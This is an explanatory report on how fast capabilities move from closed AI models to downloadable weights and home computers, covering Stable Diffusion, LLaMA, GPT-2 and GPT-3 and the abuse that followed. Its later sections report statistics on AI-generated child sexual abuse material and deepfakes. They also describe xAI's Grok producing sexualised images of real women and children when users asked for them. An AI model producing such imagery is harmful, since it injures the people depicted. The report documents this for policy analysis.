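# How quickly open release brings AI capabilities from closed systems to ordinary users' hardware

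## Open weights, closed models and the "Stable Diffusion moment"

A new AI capability usually appears first in a closed model, which outsiders can use only through its developer's website or programming interface. Some months later, another developer publishes a model that performs about as well and that anyone can download. Later still, a model of similar ability runs on a single desktop or laptop, so people can use the capability without going through a company. The length of these delays matters to anyone who needs time to prepare, such as a software firm repairing security holes or a government writing rules.

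A "Stable Diffusion moment" is the arrival of an AI capability on home computers. The name comes from the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose open release in August 2022 let ordinary people run it on their own machines. Seven months later, the programmer Simon Willison used the phrase for language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Why a costly model is cheap to copy

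A language model is a long, fixed sequence of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that hold what the model has learned. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as learned parameters that sit on top of a model's architecture and turn an input into an output. The architecture is the plan of the calculation and may fit in a short paper.

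Training sets a model's weights. The developer feeds the network trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and has it predict each next token. After every batch, software adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that would have improved the predictions. This occupies large clusters of specialised chips for weeks or months, and for a leading model it costs many millions of dollars. Published costs for single models are rare, but company spending gives an idea of the scale. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That sum also covers experiments and serving customers, so it is far more than the cost of training one model.

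Inference means using the finished model. The computer holds the weights in memory, runs the user's text through them, produces one token, and repeats. The weights don't change. The computer needs only enough memory to hold them and enough speed to keep the wait bearable.

The whole result of training is a file of numbers, and its size is the number of weights times the bits each one takes. The smallest version of LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in February 2023, has roughly 7 billion weights, which fill about 13.5 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Anyone who copies that file gets the result of Meta's training run and pays only for bandwidth, electricity and a machine to run it on.

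### Forms of release

Developers choose how much of a system to release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, from systems whose existence may be secret to systems published with every component. Five forms cover nearly every case if we count websites and programming interfaces as one and divide downloadable models by licence.

| Form | What outsiders receive | Examples |
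|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | At most an announcement, a paper and some samples | DeepMind's Gopher and Google's Imagen, as first announced |
| Hosted | Answers over the internet; the weights stay on the developer's side | Midjourney, GPT-3, Claude |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | The weights, with conditions on who may use them or for what | Kimi K3, Llama 4 |
| Open weights, permissive licence | The weights, free to use, change and sell if the copyright notice stays | GLM-5.2, OpenAI's gpt-oss |
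| Fully open source | Weights, training code and training data | Pythia, OLMo |

The biggest change comes when a model goes from hosted to downloadable. A company that hosts its model can log what users do, limit how much they use it, filter the answers and close accounts. Solaiman notes that once the weights are on other people's disks, misuse becomes hard to track and users can more easily disable safety controls such as content filters. The developer also cannot take the weights back. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that people can keep copying and sharing published weights indefinitely. Giving the weights only to approved people is weak protection, because any of them can pass the file on. Meta tried this with LLaMA, and a download link was circulating within days.

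A model can also move along the scale. OpenAI released its 2019 model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, studying possible harms between releases. A current case is M4, which the Chinese company MiniMax (2026) describes as its most intelligent model so far, with 2.74 trillion weights. According to *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a post of 4 December on the Korean PyTorch users' forum, MiniMax had promised the weights but had published neither them nor a licence, so M4 was still a hosted model that people could use only through the company's own services.

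In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, divides their licences into permissive ones, chiefly the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences long used for software, and custom ones with extra conditions. Some custom licences require companies above a certain revenue to sign a separate agreement. Others require a product to display the model's name, or prohibit particular uses. The terms for Google's first three Gemma generations reserved a right to restrict use remotely, which would be hard to enforce on a laptop that is offline. Lambert adds that courts have not tested many of these conditions. Permissive terms are common, though. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (2026), citing the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports in *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* that more than 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion weights have fairly permissive licences.

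Even a restrictive licence may change little for someone at home. The licence in the *Kimi-K3* repository, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lets anyone run, modify, share and sell the model. Its main restriction is that businesses selling access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot if they and their affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months. Purely internal use is exempt. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold comically low, since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The clause therefore gives Moonshot some control over cloud companies but almost none over private users. Bans on particular uses are even less effective. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

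### Open weights and open source

Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) observes that everyday usage doesn't distinguish models with public weights from models whose every component is public. The Open Source Initiative tried to settle the term's meaning with its Open Source AI Definition, which Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) dates to 28 October 2024. The definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

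The definition does not require the training data itself, but usage still varies, and Lambert reserves "open source" for models that come with it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with even the data description that the definition requires. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has an MIT licence and fails the definition only on data. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also fails because large hosting companies must ask permission to use it. Moonshot seems to accept that the model is not open source. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the company credit for consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials.

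Whether a model's data and code are public matters a lot for science, because nobody can rebuild or fully examine the model without them. It matters much less for how fast a capability spreads, because people need only the weights to run a model or train it further for a new purpose. "Open-weight" is the more exact term for any model whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public.

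### What Willison meant

On 11 March 2023, Willison (2023) reported in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* that he had just run a GPT-3 class language model on his own laptop, a few years earlier than he had expected. OpenAI hosted GPT-3 itself, and even someone with its weights would have needed several data-centre chips costing at least $8,000 each to run it. Developers had already published dozens of open language models, but Willison had found none that was at once easy to run on his own hardware, large enough to be useful (ideally as capable as GPT-3), and open enough to tinker with.

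Two things had changed. LLaMA's weights were now in circulation, and Meta reported that the 13-billion-weight version beat the far larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks. And a day earlier, Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, had released llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on a MacBook by storing each weight in 4 bits. Shrinking weights this way is called quantization, and it brought the 7-billion version down to 4 gigabytes and the 13-billion version to just under 8. Willison ran the smaller one that night and the larger one the next morning. He was excited, but he also listed spam, romance scams and automated radicalisation among the likely uses. Until then, companies such as OpenAI had provided what he called "a thin layer of defence" by controlling how people used their models, but they had no such control over a model on a private laptop.

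Two days later, in *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models*, Willison explained that by the phrase he meant that things accelerate once people can experiment with a technology. His evidence was three days of news. Hobbyists had got LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap small computer, at ten seconds per token, and on a phone at twenty-six seconds per token. A team at Stanford had released Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA that follows instructions, which the original did poorly. The team had fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on 52,000 examples for less than $600, and reported behaviour similar to that of an OpenAI model of the time. Willison saw a weakness in combining these results, because the Stanford comparison had probably used the full 16-bit weights and he had seen no solid test of how much quality the 4-bit laptop version lost.

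Three conditions for such a moment follow from his account: the weights are public, they fit on hardware that people own, and outsiders can modify the model. Willison assumed public weights and listed usefulness instead. Usefulness also matters to how long a capability took to spread, because measuring that requires specifying a level of performance.

LLaMA met the conditions one at a time, through different people. An unknown person made the weights public, Gerganov made them fit on a laptop, and the Stanford team showed how cheaply an outsider could change them. Legal permission lagged behind technical ability. Stanford barred commercial use of Alpaca, partly because LLaMA's licence did. The ban restrained companies more than people experimenting at home.

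### A model that anyone can download and few can run

A release can meet one condition and fail another. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a licence that expressly allows fine-tuning. But K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even with most of them already stored in 4 bits each, the technique that let LLaMA run on a laptop, the download is 1.56 terabytes, about 200 times the size of the file Willison ran in 2023. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case 104 billion. This reduces computation, but the other weights must remain accessible because the next token may need them. The Dell edition of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists a server with Nvidia B300 data-centre chips as the compatible hardware.

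The French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Like K3, the model is too large for a normal laptop, which has only a small fraction of the roughly 500 gigabytes that a trillion weights take at 4 bits. Solaiman (2023) had already made the general point that permission to download a model does not give anyone the equipment to run it.

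Most people who use K3 therefore reach it over the internet, as they would a closed model. Seven companies were offering it when Willison wrote about the release, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Because the weights are public, these users can switch hosts, and a firm with its own servers can run K3 without dealing with Moonshot. But K3 did not give home users what "Stable Diffusion moment" suggests, a frontier-class model on their own machines.

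### Two delays

The gap between downloading and running is why two different delays need separate names. Both start on the day a closed model first reaches some level of performance. The open-weight lag ends when an open-weight model of any size reaches that level. The local lag ends when a model that runs on one consumer machine does. If S is a score on some test, then:

- open-weight lag = first date an open-weight model scores S or more − first date a closed model did
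- local lag = first date a model on one consumer machine scores S or more − first date a closed model did

For a given score, the local lag is at least as long as the open-weight lag, because any model that people run at home has weights outside its developer's control. (This assumes leaked models count as open.) The two lags are equal when the first open-weight model to reach that score is small enough for a home computer. When that model is too large, as K3 is, the local lag lasts until someone shrinks the model enough or trains a smaller one that scores as well.

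A third quantity, the score gap, is the difference in points between open-weight and closed models on a single day. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example that distinguishes it from the lags. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index that combines several benchmarks, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60. The open-weight lag at level 51 was therefore 3.4 months, and the score gap was nine points. The lag at level 60 was still unknown because no open-weight model had reached that score.

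News reports seldom specify which delay they are describing. Tom's Hardware, a magazine about home computers, ran the typical headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which a reader could easily take as a forecast for their own PC. Four months is also the average open-weight lag that Epoch AI found for 2026. This lag compares the most capable open-weight models, whatever hardware they need, with the closed frontier, the best publicly available performance at the time. For models that fit on a consumer graphics card, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gave a less precise figure of under a year.

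In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored twenty-three below. The single-processor score may overstate what a home computer can achieve, if Mozilla's processor is a data-centre chip.

Most downloads are of small models. According to Hugging Face figures reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026) in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"*, models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads to date among all models of known size, and those with more than 100 billion, such as Kimi K3, account for 1%.

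## How Stable Diffusion reached home computers, and what followed

On 6 April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a closed model that turns a written description into a picture. The news site ForkLog, which reproduced the announcement, reported that the model's images were 1,024 pixels, four times the resolution of OpenAI's first version. At first only 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people could use it, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), and everyone else joined a queue. On 18 May *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) announced that OpenAI would let in up to 1,000 people a week. On 20 July OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) promised invitations to a million people over the following weeks. Each would get some free credits every month and could buy about 460 more images for $15.

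By then a rival, Stable Diffusion, was almost ready. Robin Rombach of LMU Munich and Patrick Esser of the company Runway led the work, and the start-up Stability AI provided the computing. On 10 August, Kirn (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release* that the code was out and academic researchers could get access. Just over a thousand of them had access by the following week, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, dates the public release of the weights to 22 August.

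Stable Diffusion's release on 22 August came 138 days, or about four and a half months, after DALL-E 2's announcement on 6 April. The published file ran on gaming computers from the first day, so the open-weight lag and the local lag were the same. OpenAI kept its waitlist for DALL-E 2 until 28 September, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) reported. For 37 days, anyone with a suitable graphics card could use Stable Diffusion while others were still waiting for DALL-E 2.

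The figure of 138 days assumes that Stable Diffusion was as good as DALL-E 2, which depends on the task. Stable Diffusion's pictures were half as wide, at 512 pixels. About three weeks after its release, Willison told the podcast The Changelog that DALL-E 2 could follow a request for three pelicans in hats sitting on a deck next to a big dog, but that he didn't get the results he wanted when he tried such things with Stable Diffusion. The developers' own *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, published under the name of the Munich research group CompVis, lists a red cube on top of a blue sphere as a request the model handles badly, and adds that the model cannot write legible text. Four and a half months seems fair for an attractive picture from a short prompt, but the lag was longer for a scene with several objects in set positions.

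The open developers had published their method in December 2021, four months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April. DALL-E 2 may still have sped up their work. OpenAI had warned, in a document on the model's risks quoted by an article in the AI Incident Database, that even a harmless preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment" in similar technology. Stability AI named DALL-E 2 among the models whose insights had gone into Stable Diffusion.

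### Why the model fitted a gaming card

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, software adds a random amount of noise to a picture, and the network predicts that noise. To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it a little at a time, with the user's text guiding each step.

Each denoising step requires a full run of the network, and the best earlier models ran it over every pixel. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that training one of the strongest models took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100, a data-centre chip. Making 50,000 sample images took about five days on the newer A100. A single image could need from 25 to 1,000 steps.

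Their remedy was to shrink the picture first. Most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people barely notice, and a pixel-based model spends much of its effort on them. Rombach and colleagues therefore trained a separate network, an autoencoder, whose first half compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers (the latent) and whose second half rebuilds the picture from the grid. The diffusion model works only on the grid. In Stable Diffusion, generation goes like this:

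1. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers.
2. The program fills a small grid with random noise.
3. A second network, the U-Net, predicts the noise in the grid, and the program removes part of it. This step repeats, often about 50 times.
4. The autoencoder's second half turns the finished grid into a full-size picture. This happens once.

A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, to a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers per cell, or 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384. The repeated denoising step therefore handles 48 times fewer numbers.

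In symbols, training minimises

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖² ]

where z_t is the grid after the software has added noise of level t, ε is that noise, y is the caption, τ is the text encoder and ε_θ is the U-Net's prediction. E stands for the average over training pictures, noise and noise levels. Pixel-based diffusion uses the same formula with the picture in place of the grid.

Rombach and colleagues tested how much compression works best by training models that divided each side of the image by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, all for the same number of steps on a single A100. They scored the results by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. With little or no compression, training was slow. At 32, quality soon stopped improving because the autoencoder had discarded too much information. Factors from 4 to 16 worked well,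 and after two million steps the model that divided by 8 was 38 FID points better than the pixel-based one. In a separate test on filling in missing parts of a picture, the compressed models ran at least 2.7 times as fast and improved FID by a factor of at least 1.6.

Compression also allowed a smaller network. The team's text-to-image model had 1.45 billion weights and scored 12.63 on a standard set of captioned photographs. GLIDE, an OpenAI model with about 6 billion weights, scored 12.24. DALL-E 2 was built around GLIDE. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), the DALL-E 2 paper, identifies its main image network as the 3.5-billion-weight GLIDE model. DALL-E 2 also needed other networks, including two that enlarged the picture from 64 to 256 and then to 1,024 pixels a side, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023).

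Stable Diffusion was smaller still. A copy of the developers' notes on Hugging Face lists 860 million weights in the U-Net and 123 million in the text encoder. At 32 bits (4 bytes) each, these weights take up 3.9 gigabytes of the 4.2-gigabyte file, and the autoencoder takes up most of the rest. Storing the weights in 16 bits halves the file to 2.1 gigabytes. DALL-E 2's main image network alone would have taken 14 gigabytes at 32 bits.

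To run the model, a graphics card also needs working memory beyond what the weights take up. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, which accompanied the researchers' version, put the total at under 10 gigabytes. The company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* gave a lower figure of 6.9 gigabytes. Ordinary gaming cards of 2022 had 8 to 12 gigabytes, so the model fitted with little memory to spare.

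Training Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 chip-hours on 256 A100 chips, or about 24 days of continuous running. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* takes its figure from Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, who was quoting market rates. He also guessed that DALL-E 2 had needed about a million chip-hours, but he was a competitor and hadn't seen the model's internals. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, gives a lower figure for Stable Diffusion of around $300,000, also from Mostaque, and a start-up could afford either amount.

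Training soon became cheaper. Clark reports that by May 2023 Mosaic had trained a comparable model from scratch for under $50,000, down from $160,000 on its earlier attempt. In 2025 *Stretching Each Dollar* described an image model that cost $1,890 to train and scored an FID of 12.7, close to the 12.63 of the 2021 latent model. FID is a crude measure of image quality, and the two tests may differ in detail. Still, even if a developer had withheld a picture generator of 2022 quality, a hobbyist could by then have afforded to train one.

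### What users added

Users began building on Stable Diffusion within days of its release. When Willison wrote his post, a week after the release, people could run the model on their own computers through a free web interface instead of typing commands. Stability AI had said that a version for Apple's M1 and M2 chips would follow "in the coming period", but the programmer Ben Firshman published instructions for the M1 within that first week. Another user was demonstrating a Photoshop plug-in, and a third had put a clip from Disney's *Aladdin* through the model frame by frame to get a rough 3D animation. Two weeks later there was a Mac application that installed with one click. One of the podcast's hosts first paid $10 on Stability AI's website, then ran the model from the command line, then switched to the app.

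Willison was most taken with img2img, a mode that starts from a picture instead of pure noise. The program adds some noise to the user's picture, then removes it guided by a prompt, which changes the details but keeps the composition. In his example, it turned a crude drawing in flat colours into a detailed picture of a city under a glass dome. He had never managed to get an exact composition from DALL-E 2 with words alone.

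Three later techniques changed what Stable Diffusion could draw, and two of them came from other fields or other models. Google researchers published DreamBooth in August 2022 and tested it on Imagen, Google's closed image model. DreamBooth fine-tunes a generator on a few pictures of one subject, such as a particular dog, and ties that subject to a rare word that the user can put in any prompt. Google did not release Imagen, but within weeks a programmer had adapted the method to Stable Diffusion. Such fine-tuning cost very little. *Fine-tuning stable diffusion models*, by Balaban, Li and Pinkney, describes a version that draws Pokémon-like creatures, which cost $10 to train and went on to produce millions of images.

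Microsoft researchers devised LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, for language models in 2021. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that are added to them. If a layer is a table W with d rows and k columns, LoRA learns two thin tables, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns, and the layer then uses W + BA. With r at 4 or 8 and d and k in the hundreds or thousands, B and A together hold a tiny fraction of the numbers in W. Users began applying LoRA to Stable Diffusion in December 2022. They could then share an add-on of a few megabytes instead of a modified model of several gigabytes, and thousands did.

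ControlNet, by Lvmin Zhang and Maneesh Agrawala at Stanford, followed in February 2023. It makes the generated picture follow a guide, which can be an outline, a depth map or a stick figure in a pose. It freezes the original network, trains a copy of part of it on pairs of guides and pictures, and feeds the copy's output back into the original.

| Addition | In use with Stable Diffusion from | What DALL-E 2 offered at the time |
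|---|---|---|
| Running on the user's own computer | August 2022 | Nothing; website only, with a programming interface still in testing in late September |
| img2img | August 2022 | Edits to selected areas, and variations on an uploaded image |
| DreamBooth | September 2022 | No training by customers |
| LoRA | December 2022 | No training by customers |
| ControlNet | February 2023 | No control by pose, outline or depth |

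DALL-E 2 could edit parts of a picture from the start, and that summer OpenAI added outpainting, which extends a picture beyond its edges. Closed models also had active communities. Midjourney, the other leading service, ran inside the chat platform Discord, where users could see one another's prompts and results, and Willison thought this was why its output kept improving. But customers of a hosted service can only improve their prompts, because changing the model requires either its weights or a company willing to build the feature.

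By March 2023, Willison had the impression that ControlNet had made Stable Diffusion more capable than both Midjourney and DALL-E. This was one well-informed user's opinion, not a measurement. If he was right, outsiders took a model that began some way behind and made it the leader within seven months, without retraining it from scratch.

### The record of abuse

Rombach and colleagues had warned in their 2021 paper that cheaper image generation would make it easier to create and spread manipulated pictures, and that deepfakes disproportionately affect women.

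DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had very different protections. OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from DALL-E 2's training data. It rejected uploads that contained realistic faces, blocked attempts to depict public figures, and employed people to review flagged images. Stable Diffusion came with a licence that forbade various uses and a filter that was on by default, but Stability AI said in its announcement that users could readily adjust the filter. Stable Diffusion's training data came from LAION-5B, a public list of nearly six billion links to captioned images on the web. According to a warning in the model card, this collection contained adult material.

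In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online platforms, reported a search for known and suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the collection from which Stable Diffusion's training images were drawn. He compared entries with databases of fingerprints of known material, so that nobody on his team had to view the pictures, and had outside child-protection bodies check the matches. He found 3,226 suspected entries, of which those bodies had confirmed 1,008. These were a minute share of the collection, and the search doesn't establish how much they contributed to what the model can produce. Thiel thought that a model that had learned about both children and adult sexual content could combine the two anyway. LAION withdrew the collection and published a cleaned version in 2024. Thiel also urged websites to stop distributing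 models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards, but by then people had been copying them for over a year.

The longest series of counts comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and has it taken down. Its analysts first saw AI-generated examples in the spring of 2023, about eight months after the release of Stable Diffusion. That autumn they examined a single dark-web forum, where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. The analysts assessed the 11,108 that looked most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law.

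*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Internet Watch Foundation, 2026) reports that the IWF confirmed 8,029 realistic images and videos across the internet in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images for the first half of 2026, already more images than in all of 2025.

| Period | Realistic AI images | Realistic AI videos |
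|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | no figure here |

The 2024 figure for images is calculated from the 2025 total. Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts that total 14% above the 2024 total, which implies about 7,040 items for 2024, nearly all of them still images. On these numbers, the count of images fell by about a third in 2025 while the count of videos rose sharply, and the combined total hides both changes. Pandey's article also gives a slightly lower image count for 2025, 4,512, as the basis for its 40% increase.

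These counts cover only what the IWF found, and they depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports, according to Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. In 2025, AI-generated images made up only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images on which the charity acted, according to Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. A change in where analysts looked might double a count, but it would hardly explain the rise in realistic AI videos from 13 to 3,443.

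The best evidence on the use of open models for sexual deepfakes of adults is *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute. They analysed the public descriptions of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, two sites where people share them, and found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict identifiable people. All of these variants depended on public weights, and users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. Of the variants, 96% depicted women, and many were explicitly intended for sexual images. The researchers couldn't measure how many images people made with them, or how many of those were sexual, because that happens on private computers.

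### How much is due to open models

The IWF does not record which tool made each image or video, so no one can divide its totals between open and hosted tools. It says that the spread of open-source video models in 2025 "may also have contributed" to the rise in videos, and its analysts have seen a shift from still images to video as the tools became more accessible. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* provides firmer evidence, reporting that offenders make and share models of known victims, which they can do only with weights they control. At least that part of the harm therefore comes from open release or leaks.

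Open and hosted systems also overlap. The IWF found subscription sites that offered customers a choice of models of children. Customers use such a site as a hosted service, but it very probably runs on modified open weights, since no large developer sells such a thing. Many apps that produce fake nudes are likely to work the same way. Other figures can't be attributed to open or hosted systems specifically, or even to AI. British children made 420 reports in the first half of 2026 of nude or sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, against 397 in all of 2025, but CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that the total includes ordinary photo editing.

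Hosted services leave records of what users generate. Jang reported in May 2022 that OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the DALL-E 2 images that users downloaded or shared publicly, and that reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those as violations and closed the accounts. That makes at most 15 confirmed violations of any kind per 100,000 images. The number is flattering because the users were a selected group who knew that OpenAI was watching, and it covers only what the filters caught. No comparable figure exists for Stable Diffusion, because nobody sees what people generate at home.

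A company can also run a hosted model badly. Around the turn of 2026, users of X used its built-in AI, xAI's Grok, to undress or sexualise real women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. These figures aren't comparable with the IWF's, which count only illegal material, because the group used a broader category. Even so, a single hosted service may have done damage on a scale that few open models could match, because hundreds of millions of people could use it without installing anything. Because Grok was hosted, X could restrict the feature for every user at once, and it did so within weeks under pressure from several governments, whereas no one can restrict Stable Diffusion 1.5 in this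 way.

### Why images came first

Size is part of the reason people could run Stable Diffusion at home but not GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, about 180 times as many as Stable Diffusion, and no gaming card could hold it. Willison found it somewhat surprising that text models needed to be so much larger than image models.

Pictures are also easy to judge. Someone who tries a new setting or a fine-tuned version can tell within seconds whether it worked, and one good picture out of four may be all they wanted. Thousands of hobbyists could therefore improve Stable Diffusion without running formal tests. Text is harder to judge because a false statement reads as smoothly as a true one, and a model compressed too far may produce fluent conversation but fail at arithmetic. Measurements of the delay for language models therefore rely on benchmarks, while for Stable Diffusion, comparing two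 dates and looking at the pictures gives a rough estimate.

Stable Diffusion and LLaMA are most alike in what happened after release, when outsiders adapted both quickly and cheaply. LoRA, a fine-tuning method, spread from language models to image models, and hobbyists were soon using it on LLaMA.

The Stable Diffusion case is a weaker guide to the length of the delay. With images, a single release made the model both openly available and able to run on home computers. For the strongest language models, those two steps no longer happen together, as Kimi K3 shows. The timing of harms may also differ. The image generators of 2022 were already good enough for much of the abuse that followed, so later progress at the frontier mattered less than their release. Some uses of language models, such as finding unknown flaws in well-tested software, require a high level of skill, so for those uses it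 matters a great deal when open models reach that level.

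## How language models were copied, leaked and released, 2019 to 2023

Between 2019 and 2023, the abilities of closed language models reached the public by four routes. Outsiders trained a similar model from scratch (replication), someone shared weights without permission (a leak), a developer published its own weights (release), or outsiders trained a weaker model on a stronger one's answers (imitation). This took from under four months to almost three years. The shortest delays are the least reliable because they come from imitations, whose quality people overestimated.

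### Replicating GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI released only the smallest of the model's four versions. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI knew that some other researchers could reproduce and publish the full model, but it expected few to do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss how to publish such systems.

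The middle sizes followed in May and August. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the full model's release to 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had not worked on language models before, had published their own version with 1.5 billion weights. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes their method. OpenAI had disclosed that its training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, so the students built a similar collection from a public archive of Reddit posts. They took their code and most of their settings from Grover, a similar model by researchers in Seattle. They estimated that training used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided through a research programme. On most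 test texts their model predicted the next word about as well as OpenAI's. They had tried several times to get missing details from OpenAI, without success.

Their post appeared between OpenAI's August and November releases, so the delay was between six and nine months. The model's 1.5 billion weights take up 3 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A gaming computer of the time could hold that much, so the open-weight lag and the local lag were the same.

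Other people could have published sooner. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although it knew of no public model of the full size. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Because the model was so cheap to copy, the delay depended partly on whether the people who could copy it chose not to publish.

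OpenAI and its partners spent the nine months studying misuse. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-weight version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone.

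OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller versions. Solaiman and colleagues watched online forums and saw some talk of misuse, mostly from people who understood little about the technology, and this talk had declined by May. They also concluded that secrecy was no longer workable, since motivated people could replicate the results from what OpenAI had already published. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research association, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was "a useful experiment", while other researchers thought the replicas had made it pointless. The delay probably prevented little harm, because the full model was only slightly more convincing than one already in circulation.

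### Replicating GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a May 2020 paper, was far harder to copy than GPT-2. It had 175 billion weights and took about a hundred times as much computation to train. OpenAI published no smaller versions and let people use the model only through a programming interface.

EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. It released GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, in June 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022. The cloud company CoreWeave lent the chips for GPT-NeoX-20B, partly to test its own hardware. The model was trained with only about a sixth of the computation used for GPT-3 and performed significantly worse.

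Meta came closer to GPT-3 in May 2022 with OPT, a family of models whose largest member had the same number of weights, 175 billion. *OPT* (2022) calls that model comparable to GPT-3, but Meta gave the model's weights only to researchers who applied. In July an international collaboration called BigScience released BLOOM, a model of about the same size that anyone could download. French research agencies had supplied €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer to train it.

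The most detailed account of these efforts is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier. He spent about 500 hours studying nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted some 30 experts. He counted a model as a replica if a team had trained it from scratch with the same design and it scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.

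Cottier measured two delays from GPT-3's publication. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months, but it told nobody outside the company for another year and never released the weights. The first model as good as GPT-3 that outsiders could obtain, OPT-175B, came after 23 months.

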